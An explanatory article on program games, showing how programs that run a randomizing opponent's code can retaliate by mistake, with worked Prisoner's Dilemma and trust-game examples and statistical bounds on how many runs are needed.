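# Mistaken retaliation when programs estimate a randomizing opponent by running its code

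## Games played by programs that can run each other

In a program game, players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action for its player. Cooperation can be stable where it would collapse between ordinary players, because a program can make its behaviour depend on what the other program is or does. The most direct way to learn what the other program does is to run it. But a program that randomizes may cooperate in one run and defect in the next, so a run shows only what it might do. Mistaken retaliation happens when a program punishes the other side because of such runs, although the other side did nothing wrong.

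Few games work this way today. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests program games as a model for AI agents that can read each other's source code, smart contracts (agreements that run as code) and human institutions with transparent rules.

### A choice between giving 3 and keeping 1

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would rather cooperate together than defect together. Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who works on program games, describes a simple version in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Each player can either give the other player 3 or keep 1. Giving counts as cooperation and keeping as defection. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are these:

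| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player may also randomize. Call the chance that a player cooperates its cooperation probability. Because each choice adds its own separate amount to the payoffs, one line covers every case:

expected payoff = 3 × (the other's cooperation probability) + 1 − (one's own cooperation probability)

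Switching from certain defection to certain cooperation lowers a player's payoff by exactly 1, whatever the other player does, and raises the other player's payoff by 3. If the players' probabilities of cooperating are unconnected, both defect and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated. A player gains by cooperating more if each extra percentage point in its probability of cooperating raises the other's by more than a third of a point. Programs that react to each other's code can create such a connection.

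### Comparing source code

A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium* and showed that the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both sides cooperate. Each player submits a program that reads the opponent's program, cooperates if its text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already described this program in the 1980s.

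The same device supports much more than full cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that it can sustain any payoffs the players can reach by choosing independently, with or without randomizing, so long as each player gets at least what that player could secure while the others punish. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld describes an equilibrium in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. By the formula, the first player earns 3.4 and the second 1.8. The second player accepts this because any deviation triggers permanent defection and a payoff of at most 1. The example also shows that whether defecting some of the time counts as a breach depends on the standard the players hold each other to.

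Cooperation here requires the two files to be identical, so even an extra space or a harmless rewording breaks the match. Suppose one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both wanted cooperation, but because the texts differ, both programs defect, and each player gets 2 less than if the files had matched. Programmers who can talk beforehand may agree on a file, but those who work independently are unlikely to write identical text. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, therefore judged this equilibrium fragile and unlikely to arise in practice.

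### Running the opponent

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) developed programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other, but such proofs may be out of reach when the opponent is, for example, a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues therefore turn to programs that run their opponents, which doesn't require understanding the opponent's code. The program executes that code on the input it would receive in the real game and observes the resulting action. Two opponents that act alike then get the same treatment, even if their code is different.

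The obvious program of this kind simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the resulting action. It therefore defects against a program that always defects and cooperates with one that always cooperates. It would also do well if its player had to submit first and the other could then reply, since the second player would have good reason to submit a cooperative program. But if both players submit it, neither program halts. The first must run the second to choose an action, the second must then run the first, and so on without end, because neither ever produces an action to copy. Theorists can rule such programs out or assign a default action to a program that never halts. If the default is defection, both players earn 1.

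Oesterheld's 2018 paper breaks the loop with one extra line. The program, known as the ε-grounded FairBot, reads:

```
with probability ε:  return Cooperate
otherwise:           return opponent(this program)
```

The grounding probability ε (epsilon) is a small number. The last line runs the opponent's program against this one and returns the opponent's action.

Suppose that Ann and Bob both submit this program with ε = 0.1. One possible chain of calls behind Ann's action goes as follows.

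1. Ann's program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.1 would mean immediate cooperation. The draw is 0.62, so the program runs Bob's program against Ann's.
2. This run of Bob's program draws 0.35, which is again too high, and runs Ann's program against Bob's.
3. The new run of Ann's program draws 0.07 and returns Cooperate.
4. The run of Bob's program copies that action and returns Cooperate. Ann's original program copies it in turn and cooperates in the real game.

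Bob's real action comes from a separate chain with separate draws, which might be one call long or thirty.

Each call has probability ε of being the last in its chain, so the chance that a chain outlasts n calls is (1 − ε)ⁿ. That number shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is what it means for the chain to end with probability 1. With ε = 0.1, about 35% of chains outlast ten calls and about one in 200 outlasts fifty. For the average length, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post that gives the program in a few lines of Python, supplies the useful fact: each call leads on average to 1 − ε further calls. The expected total is therefore

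1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε,

or ten calls in the example, nine of them after the first. (The argument needs each call to start at most one run. If every call started several, the calls could multiply faster than they end.) A smaller ε means more waiting, with an average of 100 calls at ε = 0.01. Filan finds this wasteful in the AXRP interview. Oesterheld largely agrees, though he adds that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and work out the result without making all the calls.

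The random draws affect only the length of the chain. The final call always returns Cooperate, and every earlier call copies the action it receives, so by induction a chain of any length ends in cooperation. Ann's program and Bob's program therefore both cooperate with probability 1, and each player earns 3. This works even if Ann and Bob choose different values of ε, and one of the two values can be zero.

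Could Bob gain by submitting something else? Let p be the cooperation probability of his new program against Ann's. Ann's program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a run of Bob's, so its own cooperation probability is ε + (1 − ε)p. Bob's expected payoff becomes

3[ε + (1 − ε)p] + 1 − p = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

When ε is below 2/3, Bob's expected payoff rises with p, so he does best by always cooperating. With ε = 0.1, he would earn 1.3 from constant defection and 3 from constant cooperation. At exactly 2/3 he earns 3 whatever he does, and above 2/3 Ann's program cooperates unconditionally so often that Bob does better by defecting. This agrees with the result in Oesterheld's 2022 note that two ε-grounded FairBots form an equilibrium for ε up to 2/3. The calculation assumes that Bob's program has the same p in Ann's run as in the real game, which is reasonable here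 because the program receives the same input in both and cannot tell them apart.

Against a program that always defects, Ann's program still cooperates with probability ε. At ε = 0.1, this gives Ann an expected payoff of 0.9, when she could have had 1. Her program also doesn't exploit a program that always cooperates. Oesterheld's 2018 paper compares this behaviour to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

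### What one run reveals

The ε-grounded FairBot always takes the same action against a copy of itself, even though it draws random numbers. Other programs choose the action itself at random. Cooper and colleagues model a randomizing program as a fixed procedure that receives the opponent's code and an endless list of random numbers. Given the same code and the same list, it always returns the same action. For example, a program with a cooperation probability of 0.95 might cooperate if the first number on its list is below 0.95 and defect otherwise.

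Anyone who reads this program can find the 0.95 in it. Tennenholtz's original programs returned the probabilities as their output, in a pair such as (0.95, 0.05) with one number for each action. His simplified programming language also had no loops, so every program halted. In the later models, a run returns only an action, Cooperate or Defect. Inspecting the code can reveal the probability in simple cases, but this does not work for every opponent. Cooper and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its output depends on a given source of random numbers at all. This follows from Rice's theorem, a basic result on the limits of program analysis.

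When Ann's program runs Bob's, the run uses one list of random numbers, while Bob's real action depends on another. The run is therefore an independent draw from the same distribution and doesn't reveal which action Bob's program will take in the real game. If Bob's program cooperates with probability 0.95, one run in twenty returns Defect, but after such a run the program still has a 95% chance of cooperating in the real game. In the AXRP interview, Filan describes this as sampling from the distribution of what the other player does without knowing what the other player will actually do. If all players used a common list of random numbers, their simulations could agree with each other, but this would require a shared source that everyone uses in the same way.

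Even if Ann knew that Bob cooperates exactly 95% of the time, she would still have to decide how to respond. If she always cooperates, Bob's occasional defection raises his expected payoff from 3 to 3.05 and lowers hers from 3 to 2.85. She could cancel his gain by cooperating about 98.3% of the time. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would instead always defect against Bob, leaving him with 0.05. Both responses remove the incentive to defect occasionally, but the second does far more harm if Bob's 5% was an accident or was never a breach.

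Oesterheld raises this case in the interview when Filan asks what one should want from a program equilibrium. He says a slight, harmless change to a program should leave cooperation intact, but it is unclear whether a drop from 100% to 95% cooperation counts as such a change, and the answer probably depends on the game. As he puts it, "If I defect 5% more, how much should you punish me for that?" He thinks this uncertainty is partly why papers in the field tend not to formalize such requirements.

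## Copying one run, matching an estimate, or punishing below a threshold

Suppose that Bob's program cooperates with probability p against Ann's, and that Ann's program runs it before acting. Ann has to decide in advance how her program will turn what it sees into an action. She could choose any of these rules:

- A one-run copier runs Bob's program once and plays the action that comes back.
- An estimate matcher runs Bob's program k times, counts the number X of runs that cooperate, and cooperates with probability X/k. After eight cooperative runs out of ten, it cooperates with probability 0.8.
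- A threshold punisher also runs Bob's program k times, but it cooperates only if X reaches a fixed cutoff and defects otherwise. With a cutoff of nine, eight cooperative runs out of ten lead to certain defection.

With a single run and a cutoff of one, all three rules give the same result, because the observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. They differ once k is larger than 1.

The ε-grounded FairBot from Oesterheld's 2018 paper cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent once and copies the result. Cooper and colleagues sketch a more general program that averages k independent runs of the opponent and passes the average to a policy that picks the action. They don't specify the policy, so it could match the average or punish when the average falls below a cutoff.

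Assume for now that Bob's program never runs Ann's. Then every run of Bob's program ends, and Ann can repeat it as often as she likes. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld says that if only one player simulates, that player could run the other's program 10,000 times.

### What counts as a mistake

Ann's program may misjudge how often Bob's program cooperates. Suppose Ann wants to punish only programs that cooperate less than 90% of the time, and Bob's cooperates exactly 90% of the time. If Ann's program runs Bob's ten times and gets cooperation in only eight runs, it defects, which is a false alarm because Bob's program meets her standard.

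Ann's program can also fail to match the action that Bob's program takes in the real game. For example, a run of Bob's program might return Defect, so Ann's program defects, but Bob's program then cooperates.

Ann's program may also be right about both the probability and the action but still punish a justified defection, because the action alone doesn't show why Bob's program defected. For example, Bob's program may itself have been punishing someone.

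A response can be mistaken in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose Bob's program cooperates only half the time. If Ann's program sees five cooperative runs out of ten and defects, it has judged Bob's program correctly, but Bob's program still has a 50% chance of cooperating in the real game. In the earlier false alarm, Bob's program has a 10% chance of defecting in the real game. If it does, Ann's program has misjudged the probability but matched the action by luck.

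If punishment is meant to deter, the individual hits and misses matter less than the overall rates. Bob chooses his program before anyone runs it, so he can only take into account how Ann's total probability of defecting changes with p.

### When sampling errors cancel

A program that runs its opponent's code once and copies the result cooperates with the same probability p as the opponent. If p = 0.9, it defects 10% of the time.

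This does not mean that the two players usually defect together. Ann's run and Bob's real action are separate draws, so the chance that Ann's program defects while Bob's cooperates is

(1 − p) × p = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

There is also a 9% chance of the opposite mismatch, in which Ann's program cooperates and Bob's defects. Both cooperate 81% of the time and both defect 1% of the time, so nine out of ten of the copier's defections are against an opponent that cooperates. Running Bob's program more times would give Ann a better estimate of p, but no more information about Bob's real draw.

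The estimate matcher also cooperates with probability p. Each of its k runs cooperates with probability p, so the expected number of cooperative runs is kp, and

chance of cooperating = expected value of X/k = kp/k = p.

Cooperating with probability X/k has the same effect as picking one of the k runs at random and copying it. The chosen run cooperates with probability p, like every other run, and the remaining k − 1 runs have no effect, so an estimate matcher that runs Bob's program a thousand times behaves just like a one-run copier.

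The matcher's individual estimates can still be wrong. With p = 0.9 and k = 10, exactly nine runs cooperate only 39% of the time. All ten cooperate in 35% of cases, which makes the matcher more cooperative than Bob's program, and eight or fewer cooperate in the other 26%, which makes it less cooperative. These errors cancel on average, including in the expected payoffs, because Ann's sample is independent of Bob's real action and only her overall probability of cooperating matters.

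The same holds for any response that follows a straight line. If a program cooperates with probability a + b(X/k), its overall cooperation probability is a + bp, however many runs it takes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gives 3 or keeps 1, this lets Ann reach the 98.3% cooperation rate that cancels Bob's gain from defecting 5% of the time, even if she doesn't know about the 5%. Her program can run Bob's once, cooperate if the run cooperates, and still cooperate two times out of three if the run defects. Its overall cooperation probability is then

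0.95 + 0.05 × 2/3 ≈ 0.983.

The rule's generosity is the chance that it cooperates even when the run defects. With a generosity of 2/3, the rule is the same as the ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 2/3.

### Why a cutoff produces false alarms

A threshold punisher's response jumps from certain defection to certain cooperation at the cutoff, so sampling errors do not cancel as they would if the response were linear.

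As an illustration, let p = 0.9 and k = 10, and suppose that Ann's standard is 90% cooperation. The obvious cutoff is nine cooperative runs out of ten. The relevant probabilities are

P(X = 10) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

P(X = 9) = 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387.

The punisher therefore defects about 26.4% of the time, even though Bob's program exactly meets the standard. If Ann instead requires all ten runs to cooperate, her program defects 65.1% of the time. The table also shows the chance that the punisher defects while Bob's program cooperates, and the expected payoffs in the same Prisoner's Dilemma.

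| Ann's rule | Ann defects | Ann defects while Bob cooperates | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-run copier | 10% | 9% | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Estimate matcher, 10 runs | 10% | 9% | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Threshold punisher, 9 of 10 | 26.4% | 23.8% | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| Threshold punisher, 10 of 10 | 65.1% | 58.6% | 3.35 | 1.15 |

The matcher and the punisher respond differently to a lucky sample. When all ten runs cooperate, the matcher cooperates more often than Bob's program does, which makes up for its harsher response when eight or fewer runs cooperate. The nine-of-ten punisher already cooperates for certain after nine cooperative runs, so a tenth cannot raise its cooperation any further to make up for unlucky samples.

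A gentler rule has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose Ann's program runs its opponent ten times and counts X cooperative runs. It always cooperates if X is nine or ten, and otherwise cooperates with probability X/9. If the program were given the true value p = 0.9, it would always cooperate. Working from ten runs, it defects about 3.9% of the time. This rule has no sudden jump, but its probability of cooperating stops rising once the observed frequency reaches 0.9, and that is enough to create a bias.

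In this example, if p stays fixed, each extra defection caused by a false alarm in Ann's program lowers Bob's payoff by 3 and raises Ann's by 1. Ann therefore could not tell from her own payoff that her program was retaliating by mistake.

The cutoff separates good opponents from bad ones more sharply than copying one run does. If Bob's program cooperates only half the time, the nine-of-ten punisher cooperates with it about 1% of the time, while the copier cooperates 50% of the time. But Ann doesn't need the cutoff to deter Bob from defecting here, because copying one run already makes constant cooperation his best choice.

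### Why take a second run?

One run is not always enough. Cooper and colleagues give an example based on a trust game, in which one player must decide whether to rely on the other's fairness. Ann starts with $3. She can keep it or send it to Bob, in which case the amount doubles to $6. Bob can then be fair and return $4, or be greedy and keep everything. The payoffs, with Ann's first, are as follows:

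| | Bob is fair | Bob is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Ann sends** | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |

Both players would rather have the fair exchange than have Ann keep the money. But if Ann sends it, Bob gets $4 more by being greedy. If Ann expects this, she keeps her $3.

Suppose that Ann submits a program that runs Bob's once and sends the money only if that run is fair. Let p now be the probability that Bob's program is fair. Ann's program sends with probability p. If it does, Bob receives 2 with probability p and 6 with probability 1 − p. His expected payoff is

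p × [2p + 6(1 − p)] = 6p − 4p².

Bob earns 2 if he is always fair, but he does best by being greedy a quarter of the time. The slope of his payoff is 6 − 8p, which is zero at p = 3/4, where he earns 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25. Ann then earns 3 on average whether her program sends or keeps, so she gains nothing from trusting him.

A single run fails here because it cannot predict Bob's real action. Ann's program mostly refuses to send when Bob would have been fair. Suppose he is greedy with a small probability δ. He gains an extra 4 with probability close to δ, because Ann's program has usually sent the money, and loses 2 with probability close to δ, because her test run sometimes turns out greedy. His net gain is about 2δ. If the run could predict his action, Ann's program would refuse exactly when he was about to be greedy, so he would earn 2p and do best by always being fair.

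Cooper and colleagues make the same comparison of 4 with 2 when they show that their main family of programs cannot sustain the fair exchange in this game without shared random numbers. They then propose a different program for Ann. It runs Bob's program twice, once with the odd entries in its list of random numbers and once with the even entries, and sends only if both runs are fair. Bob submits a program that is always fair.

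They describe it as easy to show that this is an equilibrium. The two runs are independent, so Ann's program now sends with probability p², and Bob's expected payoff becomes

p² × [2p + 6(1 − p)] = 6p² − 4p³.

The slope of Bob's payoff with respect to p is 12p(1 − p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so his payoff rises until p = 1, where he earns 2. His payoff depends on his code only through p, so no other program can earn him more. Ann earns 4 against a program that is always fair, and 4 is the most she can get in this game, so neither player has a reason to switch.

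Two runs are just enough to deter greed. If Bob is greedy with probability δ = 5%, his payoff falls from 2 to about 1.986, whereas with a single run it would rise to 2.09. When δ is small, the second run roughly doubles the chance of catching him, so his expected loss matches his expected gain of 4δ except for smaller terms, which make greed a slight net loss.

The second run would make no difference if Ann used an estimate matcher. After one fair run out of two, that program would send with probability 1/2. Its overall probability of sending would still be p, so Bob could again earn 2.25. Ann deters him by requiring both runs to be fair, which is a threshold rule.

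The two-run program deters deliberate greed, but it also makes Ann miss more good opportunities when Bob's program is greedy only by accident. With an accident rate of 5%, the one-run program refuses to send 5% of the time and the two-run program refuses 9.75% of the time. Ann would earn 3.8 on average by sending to such a program, compared with 3 by keeping.

Copying a single run worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each player's choice adds a separate amount to the payoffs. In the trust game, Bob gains from greed only when Ann sends, so his payoff depends on which actions occur together. A program that copies one run punishes at the right overall rate, but it cannot make the punishment coincide with the greed.

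### Programs that receive the probability itself

These false alarms arise because a run returns only an action. Some models instead let a program learn its opponent's probabilities. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld suggests that a condition such as "if the opponent cooperates with probability at least such and such" can be well defined.

One program of this type, NicerBot, cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. It gets that probability from a reflective oracle, a hypothetical machine, defined in the forum post *reflective oracles and superationality*, that answers questions about randomizing programs. Ann can ask whether the chance that Bob's program cooperates is above some number. The oracle must answer yes if the chance is higher and no if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may give either answer. This works even if Bob's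 program uses the oracle too, so two programs can query the oracle about each other without starting an endless chain of runs.

Ann can find the probability by repeated halving. She first asks whether it is above 1/2, then whether it is above 3/4 if the answer was yes or 1/4 if it was no, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to within about a tenth of a percentage point, while an estimate from ten ordinary runs is typically off by about nine and a half points when p = 0.9.

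If both players submit NicerBot, their cooperation probabilities a and b must satisfy

a = ε + (1 − ε)b

b = ε + (1 − ε)a.

The first equation implies that 1 − a = (1 − ε)(1 − b), and the second gives the same relation with a and b exchanged. Together they give 1 − a = (1 − ε)²(1 − a). If ε is positive, this requires a = 1 and therefore b = 1, so both programs always cooperate. If ε = 0, any a = b satisfies the equations, including a = b = 0. A positive ε is therefore still needed to guarantee cooperation, even though it isn't needed here to end a chain of simulations.

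Against a program that always defects, NicerBot defects with probability 1 − ε. In both cases it acts with the same probabilities as the ε-grounded FairBot, which has far less information about its opponent. Knowing the opponent's exact probabilities gives NicerBot no advantage because its response is proportional, and responding proportionally to a single run already produces the right average.

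Exact knowledge helps a threshold punisher by removing sampling error, but the punisher can still defect for a bad reason if its cutoff is badly chosen. Oesterheld's 2022 note gives an example by generalising PrudentBot to randomizing opponents. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to cooperate with suitable opponents but defect against those that cooperate unconditionally. Oesterheld's version cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect with probability at least θ (theta) against a program that always defects.

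An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 defects against a program that always defects exactly 90% of the time. If PrudentBot's cutoff θ is 0.9, it and the FairBot cooperate, and each earns 3. If θ = 0.95, PrudentBot defects, and its player earns 1.3 while the other earns 0.9, as with any program that always defects against this FairBot. Cooperation fails because the higher cutoff doesn't allow for the 10% chance of cooperation that the FairBot uses to end its simulations, even though neither program has sampled anything or misjudged a probability.

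Other programs output their probabilities. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study when players with private information can safely reveal it and cooperate. For example, a country may know the strength of its own army while its rival does not. Their programs extend the ε-grounded approach to this setting, with a shared random signal that makes the simulations end together.

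As Cooper and colleagues explain in a comparison of the two approaches, DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs return mixed strategies, meaning the probabilities with which they would take each action. The players first agree on a strategy for each player. With probability ε, a program plays its agreed strategy without running its opponents. Otherwise it runs every opponent and checks whether they return their agreed strategies. If they do, it plays its own, and if not, it switches to the strategy that keeps the deviating player's payoff lowest.

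One run of each opponent is enough for this check. Suppose the agreed strategy tells Bob to cooperate 95% of the time. If his program returns 0.95, Ann's program can confirm that it matches, and if it returns 0.94, her program can detect the difference. If a run returned only an action, Cooperate or Defect, either version of his program could have produced it.

The check is reliable only if the rules of the game require Bob's real action to be drawn from the probabilities his program returns. If his program could return 0.95 and then choose its action in some other way, Ann would have to go back to running it and looking at its actions.

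## How many runs and how much tolerance

A threshold punisher sometimes punishes opponents that meet its standard. Ann can make this rarer by running Bob's program more times, tolerating a larger shortfall, or both. But extra runs take time, and more tolerance makes it easier for Bob to defect on purpose without being punished.

Suppose, as before, that Bob's program never runs Ann's. Suppose also that the runs of Bob's program are independent of one another, although a program could be designed to prevent this. Ann's program then has to use a sample of runs to test whether an unknown probability is high enough. Computer scientists face the same problem when they check systems that behave randomly. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, describe methods that run such a system many times to test whether it has a property with at least a required probability. These methods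 require only the ability to execute the system.

### False alarms and missed detections

Let r be the minimum cooperation probability that Ann requires, for example 0.95. Besides false alarms (type I errors), her program can make missed detections (type II errors), where it cooperates with an opponent whose cooperation probability is below r.

No number of runs makes both errors rare against every opponent. A program that cooperates 95% of the time meets the standard and one that cooperates 94.99% of the time does not, but their runs look almost the same, so Ann's program will punish both about equally often. If it rarely punishes the first, it will also rarely punish the second. Legay and Delahaye describe the usual solution, an indifference region, which is a range of probabilities around the threshold where the tester accepts either verdict. Ann might want her program to reliably cooperate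 with opponents at 95% or above and reliably punish those at 85% or below, while accepting either response in between.

A small study of human players shows how easily both errors arise. Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, tested whether 500 people played rock-paper-scissors at random, using 50 plays from each. One part of the test checked whether a player chose each option about a third of the time, and the other checked whether successive plays were independent. At a 5% significance level, the frequency check flagged 36 people. It would have flagged about 25 if all 500 had been choosing at random, so many of the 36 may be false alarms. Ganzfried concludes that the 305 people who passed the combined test were following the random strategy, but this is too strong, because someone who chose rock 40% of the time would usually pass the frequency check after only 50 plays.

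### The number of runs for a given margin

Ann can allow for bad luck by setting a tolerance margin m. Her program then runs Bob's program k times and defects only if the fraction of runs in which it cooperates is below r − m. With r = 0.95 and m = 0.05, her program defects if Bob's cooperates in fewer than 90% of the runs.

*Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding 1994, first published in 1963) gives an upper limit on the chance of a misleading sample. In MathWorld's version (*Hoeffding Inequality*), if k independent quantities each lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their sum exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most e^(−2t²/k).

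To apply this, count each defection as 1 and each cooperation as 0. If Bob's program meets the standard, a false alarm requires more than km defections above the average number. Setting t = km gives

chance of a false alarm ≤ e^(−2km²).

If Ann wants this chance to be at most α, she needs e^(−2km²) ≤ α. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

k ≥ ln(1/α) / (2m²).

For α = 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.605. A margin of 0.05 requires 4.605/0.005 ≈ 921.03 runs, which rounds up to 922. The table also gives run counts from a sharper bound that uses the required rate of 0.95.

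| Tolerance margin | Runs by Hoeffding's inequality | Runs by the Chernoff bound, for r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 231 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 922 | 223 |
| 0.02 | 5,757 | 1,224 |

Halving the margin from 0.10 to 0.05 quadruples the number of runs needed, because random errors partly cancel. With four times as many runs, the number of cooperative runs typically strays from its average by only twice as much, so the typical error as a share of all runs falls by half. If p = 0.9, the typical error is about 9.5 percentage points after ten runs and about 4.7 after forty.

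Lowering the false-alarm rate α requires far fewer extra runs than shrinking the margin, because the number of runs depends on α only through its logarithm. With a margin of 0.05, Ann needs 922 runs for a rate of 1% and 1,382, about 50% more, for a rate of 0.1%.

Many textbooks have ln(2/α) in this formula instead of ln(1/α). *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) uses ln(2/α) to limit errors in both directions, and credits Okamoto's 1959 work for the underlying bound on yes-or-no outcomes. Ann doesn't punish Bob for cooperating more than she requires, so she needs to limit errors in only one direction. With ln(2/α), she would need 1,060 runs instead of 922.

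The same inequality also limits missed detections, but only for opponents well below the cutoff. Suppose Ann uses 922 runs with a standard of 95% and a margin of 5 points, so her cutoff is 90%. A program that cooperates 85% of the time has at most a 1% chance of escaping punishment. A program that cooperates 90% of the time escapes about half the time, even though it defects twice as often as Ann's standard allows.

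### A sharper bound

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, including p = 0.5, where runs vary most. The runs of a program that cooperates 95% of the time vary much less, and the Chernoff bound takes this into account.

Let q be the chance that Bob's program defects in a run and let Y be the number of defections in k runs. For any positive number s, Y reaches (q + m)k exactly when e^(sY) reaches e^(s(q + m)k). A quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level. The average of e^(sY) is (1 − q + qeˢ)ᵏ, because the runs are independent. Therefore

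P(Y ≥ (q + m)k) ≤ [(1 − q + qeˢ) × e^(−s(q + m))]ᵏ.

Ann can choose the s that makes the right-hand side smallest. With q = 0.05 and m = 0.05, the best choice is eˢ ≈ 2.11, which makes the expression in square brackets about 0.9796. Each additional run multiplies the limit on false alarms by this number, so the limit is just below 1% after 223 runs. With Hoeffding's inequality, each run multiplies the limit by e^(−0.005) ≈ 0.9950, so it falls much more slowly.

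*Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (2018) states the optimized result as e^(−kD), where D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here it compares a defection rate of 10% with one of 5%:

D = 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.02065.

Dividing 4.605 by D gives 222.97, which rounds up to 223 runs. A lemma in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019) shows that D is always at least 2m², so the Chernoff bound never requires more runs than Hoeffding's inequality.

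Both numbers are still higher than necessary. An exact binomial calculation shows that 110 runs keep the false alarm rate at 0.9% if Ann punishes only after twelve or more defections. With 223 runs and a cutoff of 90%, the rate is about 0.1%. The bounds show how the number of runs depends on the margin, but a programmer who knows r can compute the exact probabilities and use half as many runs or fewer.

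### Stopping early

Ann's program doesn't have to fix the number of runs in advance. If the first seven runs all return Defect, there is little point in making hundreds more. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a plan that keeps collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide.

For example, suppose that Ann wants to distinguish a program that cooperates 95% of the time from one that cooperates 90% of the time, with a 1% risk of error in each case. With a fixed sample she would need a little under 600 runs. (This is more than the 110 above because she now wants to catch the 90% program reliably too.) Wald's test instead keeps a score, which starts at 1 and shows how much better the 90% hypothesis explains the runs so far. It works as follows:

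1. After a cooperative run, Ann's program multiplies the score by 0.90/0.95, because such a run is slightly less likely from the 90% program.
2. After a defection, it multiplies the score by 0.10/0.05 = 2, because a defection is twice as likely from the 90% program.
3. If the score reaches 99, it stops and punishes. If the score falls to 1/99, it stops and cooperates. Otherwise it runs Bob's program again.

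Seven defections in a row are enough for the program to punish, and 85 cooperative runs in a row are enough for it to cooperate. About thirteen cooperative runs offset one defection. The limits of 99 and 1/99 keep each error rate below about 1.01%.

According to an approximate formula in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the test takes an average of about 270 runs if Bob's program cooperates 95% of the time and about 218 if it cooperates 90% of the time. Both averages are less than half the number of runs a fixed sample needs. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer runs on average in either case.

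In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated the average saving for any two equal error rates. They treat the evidence as a continuous, randomly moving quantity, which approximates a long series of runs. The average saving is 51% at error rates of 5% and 58% at 1%, and it always lies between 36% and 75%. Savings near the upper limit are mostly of theoretical interest, since even 74% requires an error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. If the two error rates differ, there is no guaranteed minimum saving above zero.

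The saving also depends on Bob's program. If it cooperates about 92.8% of the time, the effects of cooperation and defection on the score cancel out on average. The test then takes about 560 runs, nearly as many as the fixed sample, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that the average can even exceed the fixed sample size for such intermediate rates. Bob can read Ann's code, so he could choose the rate that wastes the most of her time. A cap on runs would limit this, but Ann would have to decide what her program does when it reaches the cap.

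### Requiring perfect cooperation

The test is much simpler if Ann requires Bob's program to cooperate every time. A single defection then proves that the program fails her standard. A program that meets the standard never defects, so no number of runs can produce a false alarm.

Missed detections remain possible, because a program that defects occasionally may happen to cooperate in every run. If it cooperates with probability p, this happens with probability pᵏ. For a program that defects 5% of the time,

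0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048,

so 59 runs are enough to catch it with a probability of at least 95%. Ann can stop at the first defection, which means that she needs only about 19 runs on average against this opponent. Against one that always cooperates she needs all 59. Legay and Delahaye note that Wald's test offers no advantage over a fixed plan when the required probability is exactly 1.

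If a program defects 1% of the time, Ann needs 299 runs to catch it with the same reliability. The number of runs grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the defection rate, whereas with a tolerance margin m it grows in proportion to 1/m². Ann saves so many runs because she only has to see one defection, not estimate how common defections are.

Zero tolerance also deters Bob completely in the Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gives 3 or keeps 1. Ann's program cooperates with probability pᵏ, so Bob's expected payoff is

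3pᵏ + 1 − p.

For every k, pᵏ is at most p, so his payoff is at most 1 + 2p. It reaches 3 only if p = 1.

The rule works badly if programs can't cooperate perfectly. Suppose Bob's program has a fault that makes it defect 1% of the time. Ann then has about a 45% chance of punishing it with her 59 runs, and with 1,000 runs she is practically certain to. These punishments are correct by her standard, but she may not have meant to punish such a program. If she expects faults of this kind, she should lower the required rate and accept that she needs a margin.

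### What a known margin is worth to the opponent

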